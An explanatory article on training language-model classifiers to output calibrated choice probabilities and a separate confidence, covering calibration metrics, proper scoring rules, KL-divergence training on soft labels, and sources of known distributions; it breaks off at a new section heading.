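# Training language models to give calibrated probabilities over choices and a separate confidence

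## What the model outputs and what calibrated means

A classifier takes an input, such as an email or a doctor's note, and picks one answer from a fixed list. Developers now build many classifiers from large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. A company that lets software route its mail or block its payments also needs to know how often the software will be wrong, so that it can pass doubtful cases to a person. A classifier can supply this information as a probability for each allowed answer and a separate number for how far to rely on the result. Statisticians and weather forecasters worked out long ago how to judge such numbers. Training a language model to produce good ones is a newer problem, which drew wide attention in September 2026 when TypeSafe AI released Jev, a general model that returns decisions with probabilities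 and generates no text.

### One message, three teams

*Jev 図解ガイド*, an unofficial Japanese guide, reproduces TypeSafe AI's quick-start example, in which a model assesses whether a customer's message should go to the technical, billing or sales team. The customer writes that they have been unable to connect their Stripe payment account for three days, are losing sales and need help urgently. The model gives probabilities of 0.840 for technical, 0.159 for billing and 0.001 for sales, and a separate confidence of 0.596.

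The three probabilities, which sum to one, are the choice distribution. The confidence is a single number, and TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* lists the two as separate fields of every answer of this type. If the 0.840 is accurate, it is the chance that "technical" is right, so the confidence of 0.596 must be something else. In this example, at least, the confidence seems to summarize the distribution rather than add new information. The entropy of a distribution measures how spread out it is, from zero when one answer has all the probability to a maximum when all answers have equal shares. Dividing the entropy of these three probabilities by that maximum and subtracting the result from one gives 0.594, which differs from 0.596 by no more than the rounding of the printed probabilities allows.

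*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) lists five ways to get a confidence from a language model: use the probabilities of the words in the answer, ask the model to state a number, train a second model to predict whether the first is right, train a small predictor on the first model's internal states, or sample many answers and measure how much they agree. These numbers don't all predict the same thing, and much of the confusion about confidence comes from people not saying what the confidence is in.

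### From text to a distribution

The pretrained language model inside such a classifier is called the backbone. It splits the message into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer then revises these lists using information from the other tokens. In ordinary chat, the model then repeatedly predicts the next token and appends it to the text. A classifier can stop before this step. Hume (2026) points out in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked* that the model has already built a rich representation of the text once it has processed the prompt, and that if the task is to choose among three queues, a small function can map that representation directly to three numbers.

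That small function is a classification head. In the standard version, which Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, describes for the language model BERT, the head takes the list of numbers h at one position in the text, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights and adds a learned constant for each option:

z = W h + b

With three teams, z holds three scores. They can be any size and either sign, so they aren't probabilities yet. The softmax function makes them so:

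p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

If the scores are 4.00 for technical, 2.34 for billing and −2.73 for sales, their exponentials are 54.6, 10.4 and 0.065, which add up to 65.0. Dividing each exponential by this total gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.16 and 0.001. Adding ten to all three scores wouldn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps between scores.

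The other usual readout leaves the model unchanged. The developer lists the options in the prompt, gives each a one-token label (A, B, C), and reads the probabilities that the model assigns to those labels as the next token. The model already applies a softmax here, but over its whole vocabulary, so some probability goes to tokens that aren't labels. If A gets 0.63, B gets 0.12, C gets almost nothing and other tokens get the remaining 0.25, then dividing each label's probability by the labels' total of 0.75 gives 0.84 and 0.16 again.

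Fireworks AI's *Turn Your LLM into a Calibrated Classifier for $2* prefers this second readout because it works with standard training and serving software, whereas a new head changes the architecture. However, a label with a space in front of it may be a different token from the label without one, and some labels take several tokens. Fireworks AI also argues that the division becomes unnecessary after fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples of the task), because every training step raises the score of the correct label and lowers the scores of all other tokens, until the irrelevant ones have practically no probability left. This argument shows that the labels' probabilities will come to sum to one, but not that the split between the labels is right, which is what a user cares about.

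As Hume notes, a model that generates the text "90% confident" when asked how sure it is has not thereby established a 90% probability of being right. An alternative is repeated sampling, which means asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Roitman calculates that estimating an answer's frequency to within ten percentage points, with 95% certainty, can take 97 runs, and estimating it to within one point can take 9,604. Even then, the count only measures how often the model gives an answer, so a model can answer "technical" in 84 runs out of 100 on a message that belongs to billing.

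### What calibration requires

A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities agree with frequencies. Collect all the messages to which it gave technical 0.84, billing 0.159 and sales 0.001; about 84% of them should really belong to the technical team, and about 16% to billing. Formally, with X for the message, Y for the correct option and p̂(X) for the choice distribution,

P(Y = k | p̂(X) = q) = q_k, for every option k and every distribution q.

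For a yes-or-no question, calibration means P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p. Many evaluations check only the top answer, for example whether 84% of top answers with a probability of 0.84 are right. The same test applies to a separate confidence if that confidence predicts whether the answer is right.

Calibration is defined over groups of messages, so no single message can show that a score of 0.84 was wrong. The definition also involves a probability over messages, so whether a model is calibrated depends on both the model and the data it receives. This point is central to the argument in *Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026). Two companies may define spam identically but receive different mail, while the model gives both the same score for the same text. If 90% of the emails scored at 0.84 are spam at one company and 60% at the other, no single score for those emails would be calibrated at both.

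Calibration matters because software often acts only when a probability exceeds a threshold. Suppose routing a message automatically saves one euro when the choice is right and costs four when it is wrong. Automatic routing then saves money on average when the probability of being right exceeds 4/(4+1), or 0.8, so a message at 0.84 is routed automatically for an average gain of 20 cents. If only 70% of such messages are right, the same rule loses an average of 50 cents on each, and the outputs alone don't reveal the problem.

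### Measuring it

In a made-up example of 100 messages, the classifier gives its top answer a probability of 0.9 on 60 of them, and 48 of those answers are right. On the other 40, it gives its top answer a probability of 0.6, and 26 are right.

Expected calibration error sorts the answers into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

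ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |share right in bin b − average stated in bin b|

In the first bin the gap is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.10, and in the second it is 0.65 − 0.6 = 0.05. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. If all 100 messages go in one bin instead, the average stated probability is 0.78, the share right is 0.74, and the error falls to 0.04. The classifier is the same, but underconfidence in the second group now offsets part of the overconfidence in the first. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width and warns that the result is sensitive to this choice.

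The experiment by Fireworks AI shows why that matters. The company fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to sort news summaries into four topics, for about two dollars of computing. It measured calibration by comparing the total probability the model predicted for each topic with the number of examples that belonged there, and this ratio settled close to 1 during training. But the ratio puts all the predictions for a topic into one bin. The same kind of ratio for the 100 messages above is 78/74, or 1.05, which looks excellent. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the answers at 0.9 were right 90% of the time.

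The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A right answer at 0.9 costs 0.01 and a wrong one costs 0.81; at 0.6 the costs are 0.16 and 0.36. Over the 100 messages the average comes to 0.194. (For a whole choice distribution, the usual form adds up the squared differences over all the options.)

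Log loss is the average of −ln of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If we score each answer as right or wrong, as before, a right answer at 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 and a wrong one 2.303. At 0.6, the losses are 0.511 and 0.916. The average over the 100 messages is 0.588. Log loss penalizes confident errors much more than the Brier score does. In Roitman's example, where something given a probability of 0.99 turns out false, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while the log loss is 4.6 and has no maximum.

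### Calibrated and useless

In a mailbox where 60% of the email is spam, a classifier that returns 0.6 for every message is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of the messages given that probability are spam. It is also useless for filtering spam, since it gives every message the same score. It lacks sharpness, the ability to separate likely cases from unlikely ones.

Roitman compares it with two other classifiers on 1,000 emails. Classifier B returns 0.95 for 500 emails (400 spam) and 0.05 for the other 500 (200 spam). Classifier C returns 0.95 for 400 emails (380 spam), 0.20 for 400 (80 spam), and intermediate values for the remaining 200. The table below uses 0.70 for those 200, which gives the same total of 600 spam emails as for B. It also shows B with its two values replaced by the observed frequencies.

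| Classifier | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A: 0.60 for everything | 0 | 0.240 |
| B: 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.273 |
| B with its numbers corrected to 0.80 or 0.40 | 0 | 0.200 |
| C: 0.95, 0.70 or 0.20 | 0 | 0.125 |

Before any correction, B scores worse than A, even though B has learned something about spam and A has learned nothing. Correcting B's probabilities makes it score better than A. No correction can improve A in this way, because its output contains no information about which messages are spam.

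The Brier score equals a calibration loss (the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency), minus a sharpness term (the average squared distance of each group's frequency from the base rate), plus the variance of the outcomes, which no forecast can reduce. For B that is 0.0725 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.2725. So a bad Brier score can come from miscalibrated probabilities or from a lack of information, and the two need different remedies.

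Confidence scores can also be well calibrated yet fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each, and scored several artificial ways of assigning confidence. Always stating the average, 0.5, gave an expected calibration error of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.50 is no better than chance.) Another rule, which based confidence only on the question's difficulty, failed less obviously. Its calibration error was 0.01, its Brier score 0.17 and its AUROC 0.83. Those scores would look respectable on a leaderboard, but the rule gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence.

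Real models fail in less tidy ways. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 four-option questions to 15 commercial models and asked each for an answer and a probability. Anyone can get a Brier score of 0.1875 by guessing at random and always stating 25%. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The paper also stresses that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, which is weaker than it sounds, because the two models concerned have the same Brier score, 0.103, to three decimals. (And since the Brier score mixes calibration with sharpness, it can't settle that contest anyway.)

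### Scoring rules that reward the truth

Expected calibration error is a poor training objective if a model can score well on it by giving constant answers. A proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss.

Suppose that an email of a certain kind is spam with probability 0.7, and the classifier may report 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. With the Brier score, a report p costs (1 − p)² when the email is spam, which happens 70% of the time, and p² when it isn't:

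- Reporting 0.5 costs 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.25.
- Reporting 0.7 costs 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.
- Reporting 0.9 costs 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

Under squared error, reporting the true probability always gives the lowest expected loss. If the true probability is t, the expected loss from reporting p is (p − t)² + t(1 − t). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = t. Reports of 0.5 and 0.9 tie because both are 0.2 away from the true probability of 0.7. Log loss is also strictly proper, but it isn't symmetric. Its expected values for reports of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are 0.69, 0.61 and 0.76, so it penalizes overconfidence more than hedging. The excess over the minimum is the KL divergence, which measures how far the reported distribution is from the true one.

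Using the plain distance |p − y| as the penalty, instead of its square, rewards the model for claiming certainty. If the probability of spam is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1. Accuracy fails differently, because it gives the same score to any report above 0.5, all of which lead to the verdict "spam".

Proper scoring rules are useful for training because nobody has to know the true probability of 0.7. The model sees only emails labelled spam or not spam, but its expected loss is still lowest when it outputs the true probability. That doesn't guarantee that training on a finite set of examples will reach this minimum, or that the result will carry over to other data. Roitman writes that training with proper scoring rules makes probabilities calibrated "by construction". That is too strong, and the same guide elsewhere takes the safer position of listing calibration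 among the properties that one has to evaluate for each model.

### Two answers of fifty-fifty

A classifier should answer 0.5 when asked whether a fair coin will land heads. It should also assign 0.5 to each of two possible colours when asked what colour the kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid was on 1 April 2026, if it has no information about the answer. The kiosk question is in the style of the "unknowable" questions by ffrench-Constant and colleagues.

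The coin's uncertainty is aleatoric. It lies in the outcome itself and remains even when the true probabilities are known. The kiosk's uncertainty is epistemic: the kiosk had a definite colour, any passer-by could have reported it, and the 0.5 reflects only what the model doesn't know. (The boundary depends on what counts as given. A physicist with a high-speed camera might call the coin epistemic as well.)

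The choice distribution is the same in both cases, and both answers can be perfectly calibrated, since about half of such guesses will be right. Whether a separate confidence can distinguish the two cases depends on what it predicts. If it predicts whether the chosen answer is right, it should be 0.5 for both the coin and the kiosk, which adds nothing to the choice distribution. If it predicts how close the stated distribution is to the true one, it should be high for the coin, where the true distribution is 50/50, and low for the kiosk, where it is 100/0.

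The support message has the same ambiguity. The 0.16 for billing may mean that the company's own staff would split roughly that way over a failed payment connection, in which case a better model would return it too. Or the model may lack information about how this company divides its work, and one line of explanation in the prompt would raise the probability of one option to 0.99. The user would want to respond differently in each case, but the probabilities 0.840, 0.159 and 0.001 don't show which case applies.

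Models also handle ignorance poorly by default. On the unknowable questions in the Confidence Bench tests, the stronger models mostly reported 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options. They were right far more often than that, so the 25% was miscalibrated.

### Where a trustworthy number might come from

Some proposals for improving calibration change the training labels, because a single recorded answer is either 0 or 1 and gives the model no example of a probability such as 0.7. They find or construct examples whose true probabilities are known and train the choice distribution to match them. Others leave the distribution alone and train a separate confidence head, a small added layer that predicts how reliable the answer is. To distinguish the coin example from the kiosk example, the head needs at least some training examples with a known true distribution, because the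 model's error can be measured only on those.

Suppliers of general models say they can do the work once, in advance, for every customer. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) promises calibrated probabilities and confidence scores with every answer to users' own questions, and credits a training method based on reinforcement learning (training by reward). This is a large promise because Jev, as *Language Models for Text Classification* (Raschka, 2026) describes it, is essentially a text classifier, but far more general than task-specific ones. The promise is also a little vague, because Almeida explains "calibrated" as meaning that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. The answers for the 100 invented messages above fit that description (80% right at 0.9, 65% right at 0.6), yet they are overconfident at 0.9, where it matters most.

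Molas rejects the promise outright. If calibration depends on the user's data and the supplier has never seen that data, the outputs are only useful scores until the user recalibrates them on their own labelled examples. But users usually choose a general model because they have too few labelled examples.

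## Training the choice probabilities to match a known distribution

An ordinary training set gives a classifier only a hard label for each example, meaning a single answer without probabilities. When several people have labelled the same example, developers often keep only the majority's answer. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) argue that the majority answer is the wrong target. If 60 out of 100 careful readers call a message polite and 40 call it neutral, the model should output 0.6 and 0.4. The data contained those proportions before the developer reduced them to "polite". Training on that single label teaches the model to be certain about examples on which people disagree.

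The case is even stronger when the probabilities are objective. If an example describes drawing one ball from an urn with seven red balls and three white ones, the model should output 0.7 for red. A label of 0.7 gives the model that probability directly, while the result of a single draw reveals very little about it. The label also lets the developer check each output against the correct probability.

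### KL divergence and its gradient

Suppose that the true probabilities for a support message are p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for technical, billing and sales, and that the model returns q = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). The KL divergence of q from p is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k)

The three terms are 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.1759, 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) = 0.2773 and 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.0693, which add up to 0.171 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The sum is never negative, even though single terms can be, and it is zero only when q = p. Billing contributes most because the model gave it only a quarter of its true probability, although the model's absolute error was larger on technical.

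Splitting the logarithm gives

KL(p‖q) = −Σ p_k ln q_k − (−Σ p_k ln p_k) = H(p,q) − H(p)

The first part, the cross-entropy, is the expected log loss when outcomes follow p. The second is the entropy of p. Here they are 0.9725 and 0.8018. Training can't change the entropy of p, so minimizing the cross-entropy and minimizing the KL divergence come to the same thing. For measurement, however, the difference matters. A log loss of 0.9725 could come from a poor model or from a hard question, and only someone who knows p can work out that 0.8018 of it was unavoidable. (Reinforcement learning also uses KL divergence to keep a model close to its original version, which is a separate use of the same formula.)

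To see what training does with this loss, write q in terms of the scores z that go into the softmax. Since ln q_k = z_k − ln Σ exp(z_j), and the p_k sum to one, the cross-entropy is

H(p,q) = −Σ p_k z_k + ln Σ exp(z_j)

Its derivative with respect to z_k is −p_k + exp(z_k)/Σ exp(z_j), and the fraction is q_k. So the gradient on the scores is q − p, which in the example is (0.2, −0.15, −0.05). Training moves the scores against the gradient, so the score for technical falls and the other two rise. Subtracting this gradient once directly from the scores would change q to about (0.87, 0.07, 0.06) and cut the KL divergence from 0.171 to 0.110. In a real network, training changes the weights that produce the scores, so it also changes the outputs for similar messages.

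### Hard labels lead to the same place, more slowly

Now suppose p is unknown, and the training set contains many such messages, each with one hard label (a target with all its probability on one option) drawn from p. A "technical" label occurs 70% of the time and gives the gradient q − (1, 0, 0) = (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05), which pushes the model further in the wrong direction. A "billing" label gives (0.9, −0.95, 0.05), and a "sales" label gives (0.9, 0.05, −0.95). Weighting the three gradients by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives (0.2, −0.15, −0.05), the same gradient as before.

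In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove this for any number of options and derive the covariance of the noise, Diag(p) − pp^T. Its total variance is 1 − Σ p_k², or 0.46 in the example, while the squared length of the average gradient is 0.065. The gradient from a single label therefore has about seven times as much noise as signal. Hard labels keep moving a model that already outputs p exactly, whereas the known distribution gives it a gradient of zero.

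Known distributions make training more efficient and let us measure the error on each example, but they don't change the optimum. Training on the majority vote does change it, because the majority label for this message is always "technical", which makes (1, 0, 0) the best response. Singh and colleagues describe their experiments as comparing soft labels (whole distributions) with hard labels, but their hard labels are majority votes. The experiments are therefore good evidence against majority voting, but little evidence about hard labels in general.

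Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested the difference on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 human labels each. They trained an image network from scratch and measured its cross-entropy against the human label distributions for held-out photographs (lower is better). Training on the distributions gave 0.510. Drawing one new label per photograph before every pass through the data gave 0.505, a difference well within the noise. Training on the majority labels gave 0.728.

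The score worsened from 0.503 to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669 when the network kept the same drawn labels for 5, 10 and 50 passes instead of getting new ones. The network can probably memorize a label it sees that many times, and then the noise no longer averages out. This weakens the equivalence in practice, because an ordinary dataset has one fixed label per example. The noise then has to average out across similar examples, and there may not be many.

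With only five votes per photograph, hard labels drawn from the votes did slightly better (0.560) than training on the vote shares (0.586). Five votes give only a rough estimate of p, so fitting them exactly isn't desirable. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) reports work on texts and other data in which using the full distribution and using each annotator's judgment as a separate training example both beat more complicated methods, which is about what the mathematics would suggest.

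### When the model cannot fit the target

KL(p‖q) is called forward KL, and KL(q‖p) is called reverse KL. Both are zero at q = p and positive everywhere else. For p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), reverse KL at q = (1, 0, 0) is ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51, so Singh and colleagues are mistaken when they write that it is lowest there. The choice of loss affects the optimum only when the model lacks the capacity or information to output p.

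Suppose two kinds of message are equally common and look identical to the model, so it has to give both the same probability of being "technical". The true probability is 0.99 for one kind and 0.5 for the other. Forward KL and squared error are both lowest at the average, 0.745, while reverse KL is lowest at the normalized geometric mean, 0.909. About 74.5% of these messages are technical, so a model trained with forward KL or squared error would be calibrated on them, and one trained with reverse KL would be badly overconfident. Reverse KL also can't be used with hard labels, because it divides by the target's probabilities and a hard label contains zeros.

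Forward KL and squared error agree in that example but weigh mistakes differently. If an option has a true probability of 0.01 and the model gives it 0.0001, the error adds 0.046 to the forward KL but only 0.0001 to the squared error. A model with limited capacity will therefore fit rare options more closely under forward KL. Squared error also has a tiny gradient when the model is confidently wrong, because passing it back through the softmax multiplies each component by q_k. At q = (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), with p as before, the gradient on the first score is 0.298 for forward KL and about 0.002 for squared error. This is a practical reason to train with forward KL, even if one reports squared error.

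None of these losses takes account of the order of the options, although "very likely" is closer to "somewhat likely" than to "very unlikely". The Wasserstein distance accounts for order by measuring how much probability must move, and how far along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, tried it as a training loss. Training with it gave no lower a Wasserstein distance than training with forward KL, and a higher KL divergence, so they kept forward KL, which also works for options without an order.

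### Label smoothing and distillation

Two common techniques also replace hard labels with distributions, but neither uses the true one. Label smoothing takes a little probability from the recorded answer and spreads it evenly over all the options. With a smoothing of 10% and three options, every message labelled "technical" gets the target (0.933, 0.033, 0.033), however ambiguous the message is. Smoothing also moves the optimal prediction away from the true distribution, for example from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.663, 0.213, 0.123).

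On CIFAR-10H, smoothing the majority labels improved the cross-entropy from 0.728 to 0.626, still far from the 0.510 achieved by training on the human distributions. Smoothing also made the model worse at identifying which photographs people disagree about. The rank correlation between the spread of the model's probabilities and the spread of the human labels was 0.21 with smoothing, 0.29 with plain majority labels and 0.39 with the human distributions. Smoothing lowers a model's confidence across the board, which is useful if the model is uniformly overconfident.

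In distillation, the target is the output of another model, the teacher. The loss and gradient are the same as above, but the optimum is the teacher's distribution, including its errors. If the teacher gives 0.9 where the true probability is 0.7, a student that minimizes the loss also gives 0.9. According to *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022), earlier work found that networks trained on human label distributions generalize better than those trained by distillation or by smoothing based on commonly confused classes.

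Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, show how far a model's uncertainty can be from people's. They took ambiguous images that a generative network had made by blending two digits, with labels based on another network's probabilities, and asked people to relabel a sample. The most likely digit changed for about a third of the images. Small networks learned the smooth, informative machine-made labels easily, but the resulting uncertainty did not match people's, so those labels were the wrong target for anyone who wants to model what people see.

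### Experiments with language models

*Reasoning and Sampling-Augmented MCQ Difficulty Prediction via LLMs* (Feng, Tran and colleagues, 2025) uses the share of students choosing each option to help predict how difficult a maths question is. GPT-4o writes out the reasoning behind the correct option and the likely mistake behind each wrong one. Longformer, a smaller language model for long texts, turns each option and its explanation into a list of numbers. The system compares these lists with 1,000 simulated students of varying knowledge, applies a softmax for each student and averages the results to predict each option's share. A small network then converts the predicted shares into a difficulty. The training loss is the error in the predicted difficulty plus 0.0886 times the KL divergence between the predicted and real shares.

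The data were 317 questions from a US state's adult maths test and 327 from Eedi, a British learning platform. The best alternative, a Longformer fine-tuned on the same explanations to predict difficulty directly, had a mean squared error of 0.566 on the first set and 0.471 on the second. Feng and colleagues' method reduced these to 0.521 and 0.367. The second reduction is 22%; the paper gives 28.3% because it divides by the new error instead of the old one. More importantly, the paper doesn't report a run without the KL term or how close the predicted shares were to the real ones. The improvement could just as well come from the simulated students. The experiment therefore shows that a KL term on answer shares is workable with a few hundred questions, but it doesn't show that the term improves the predictions.

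Surveys are a cleaner test because the goal is to predict the answer shares themselves. Suh and colleagues built a dataset called SubPOP. Its training set has 3,229 questions from the American polling organization Pew, with the answer shares for 22 groups such as Southerners, Democrats or people without a high school diploma. Each prompt contains a description of a group and a question, and the model's probabilities for the option labels form the choice distribution. The researchers fine-tuned four open models with forward KL and tested them on about 500 other Pew questions, known as OpinionQA, and on 133 questions from a different survey.

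On OpinionQA, training reduced the Wasserstein distance to the human shares from 0.173 to 0.106 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.138 to 0.094 for Llama-3-70B. Giving every option the same probability scores 0.178, so Llama-2-7B was hardly better than that before training. Redrawing the human respondents at random gives 0.031, which is roughly the best possible score. The four models improved by 32% to 40% on this test (the paper's headline figure is up to 46%), but they remain far from 0.031. Suh and colleagues estimate that one of the models, Mistral-7B, would need 25 times as much data to get from 0.096 to 0.07.

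They also compared several ways of presenting the same answers to Llama-2-7B, and the result agrees with the argument about hard labels:

| Training target | Distance on OpinionQA | Distance on the other survey |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer only | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| 50 hard labels per question, in proportion to the shares | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| 100 hard labels per question, in proportion to the shares | 0.107 | 0.123 |
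| The shares themselves | 0.106 | 0.121 |

Training on only the most common answer loses most of the benefit. Replacing the shares with a hundred hard labels works almost as well, but requires a hundred times as many training examples.

In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) fine-tuned four models on three large surveys, using only the answers of individual respondents. They measured how often two independent answers to the same question match. Before training, three of the models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people do. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, the typical ratio of the model's match rate to the human rate was within 10% of 1 for every model and survey. Small amounts of data could do harm, though, and one model that started close to the human rate rose to 2.2 times that rate before it came back down.

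They also prove that the gap between the two matching rates is at most the square root of KL(p‖q). For the support message, the rates are 0.54 for p and 0.815 for q, so the gap is 0.275 and the bound is 0.413. But a small gap doesn't imply that q is close to p. A model that returned (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) would have the right matching rate but send most of the messages to the wrong team, so this measure alone isn't enough to establish that a model has learned the distribution.

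Small models can learn answer shares too. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a version of Llama with one billion parameters on a larger OpinionQA set of 1,506 questions. The average distance from the target distribution fell from 0.22 for the untrained model to 0.13 on test questions, close to the 0.12 on training questions. Rescaling the untrained model's scores by one common factor only reduced the distance to 0.17, since it can make a distribution flatter or sharper but can't change the order of the options. Jo also found that training on distributions changed the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks in unpredictable ways. A second model, trained on answers from a game show, lost its ability to write creatively. This matters less for a model used only as a classifier, but it is a risk when the same backbone must also write text.

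For ordinary text classification, Singh and colleagues directly compared training on the distribution of annotators' labels with training on majority labels. They kept a commercial text-embedding model fixed and trained only a small head on top of it. On ChaosNLI, where 100 people per item judged whether one sentence follows from another, training on the distributions reduced the KL divergence by 13%, from 0.367 to 0.319, and raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3%. On a set of politeness ratings with about seven labels per item, KL fell by 16%, from 0.430 to 0.361, and accuracy stayed at 52%. The paper's summary reports an average reduction of 32%, which matches only the result on its third dataset, a selection of CIFAR-10H photographs. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' rose from 0.13 to 0.28, so the model still predicted poorly which items people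 would disagree on.

Pavlovic and colleagues caution that accuracy gains of this kind may come partly from collecting more labels, which corrects wrong ones. Many earlier studies did not separate this effect from that of training on distributions. Compared with a control trained on the new majority labels, training on distributions still improved accuracy somewhat, but its main benefits were better calibration on difficult images and more stable training.

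### Copying the annotators' mistakes

A model that closely fits vote shares also fits their errors, including the sampling error that comes from having too few votes. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, trained models on small random samples of five surveys and treated the full surveys as the truth. The samples' average Wasserstein distance from the truth was 0.135. After fine-tuning on the samples' shares, Qwen3-4B had a distance of 0.121 and Llama3-8B had 0.139, which made Llama3-8B less accurate than the samples themselves. Huang and colleagues then added a second stage of training on how answers shift between groups that differ in one attribute, such as rural and urban respondents. Pooling these shifts over many pairs of groups reduced the distances to 0.106 for Qwen3-4B and 0.113 for Llama3-8B. A model can thus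 get closer to the truth than its own training data if training lets it combine evidence from related examples.

More votes reduce that kind of noise, but people also make errors. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), by Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each choice. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without being told who wrote them. They no longer endorsed 221 of their own 1,933 explanations, spread over 188 of the 500 items. Most of the disagreement remained after this check, so it wasn't all error, but a vote count can't distinguish a legitimate minority view from a mistake.

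The harm depends on the kind of error. If 10% of the votes on the support message were random slips, the shares would settle at (0.663, 0.213, 0.123), the same shift that label smoothing causes. The KL divergence of that distribution from the truth is below 0.004, which is negligible compared with 0.171 for the overconfident model. Shared misreadings do more harm. If a misleading phrase makes three in ten annotators choose billing instead of technical, the shares become (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the divergence rises to 0.208, and asking another thousand people would give about the same shares.

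Whether a vote share can be wrong depends on what the classifier is meant to predict. For a survey or a student's choice, the share is itself the target, so a model that matches it exactly is correct. If half of all students think that −11 + 7 is −18, a model that predicts students' answers should give −18 a probability of 0.5, but that would be a terrible output for a model meant to do the arithmetic. Singh and colleagues take the distribution of votes to be the ground truth. This is convincing for politeness, where there may be nothing to predict beyond people's judgments, but less convincing for their photographs. If 30% of viewers take a blurred dog for a cat, a model trained on their votes should learn to answer "cat" with probability 0.3, which is calibrated to viewers' answers rather than to which animal is in the photograph.

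## Where known distributions and fully labelled examples come from

Developers have to check what the probabilities in a known distribution represent, because a classifier trained on them learns to predict the same thing, whether that is viewers' votes or draws from an urn. Building a problem around an explicit rule gives exact probabilities for an artificial world. Asking many people the same question gives an estimate of how they disagree. Sampling a language model many times is the cheapest option, but it measures only how that model answers.

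### Constructed problems

Urn problems are the simplest source of known distributions. A developer can generate thousands of them with different numbers of balls and calculate the exact probabilities from the counts. But a model can solve them by division, which is unlike what it will have to do with a customer's email. Simulators can instead generate problems in which the model has to infer the probabilities from indirect evidence.

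Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, simulated travellers who choose among three flights in each of five rounds. Each traveller has one of 624 possible sets of hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price, and always takes the flight that fits them best. A program called the Bayesian Assistant starts by treating all 624 sets as equally likely, and after each choice it drops those that would have led to a different flight. If 60 sets remain and 42 of them favour flight 2, the probability that the traveller will pick flight 2 is 42/60, or 0.7. Even with the best possible use of the evidence, the Assistant recommends the right flight only 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

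A simulator written by hand covers one narrow task. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore had a language model write the simulators. The model invents a scenario, such as a tournament with only a few reported results, and some questions about it. It lists the hidden quantities, such as each player's strength, and writes a program that generates random results from them. In the simplest variant, the software runs this program many times, keeps the runs that agree with the reported results, and counts how often each answer occurs in them. Answers lie on a scale from 0 to 100, so the training target is a probability for each number. The researchers produced 14,912 scenarios with 59,633 questions about sport, healthcare and general topics.

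These targets are correct for the program, but not necessarily for real sport. If the program reduces tired players' strength by a tenth, the target depends on that figure. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model than the ones the researchers trained, gave answers further from the programs' than an untrained Llama-3-8B did. The paper treats this as a failure of Gemini, but arbitrary assumptions in the programs could equally explain it. People's estimates agree fairly well with those of earlier programs of the same type (R² = 0.77), which is somewhat reassuring.

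### Counting people's answers

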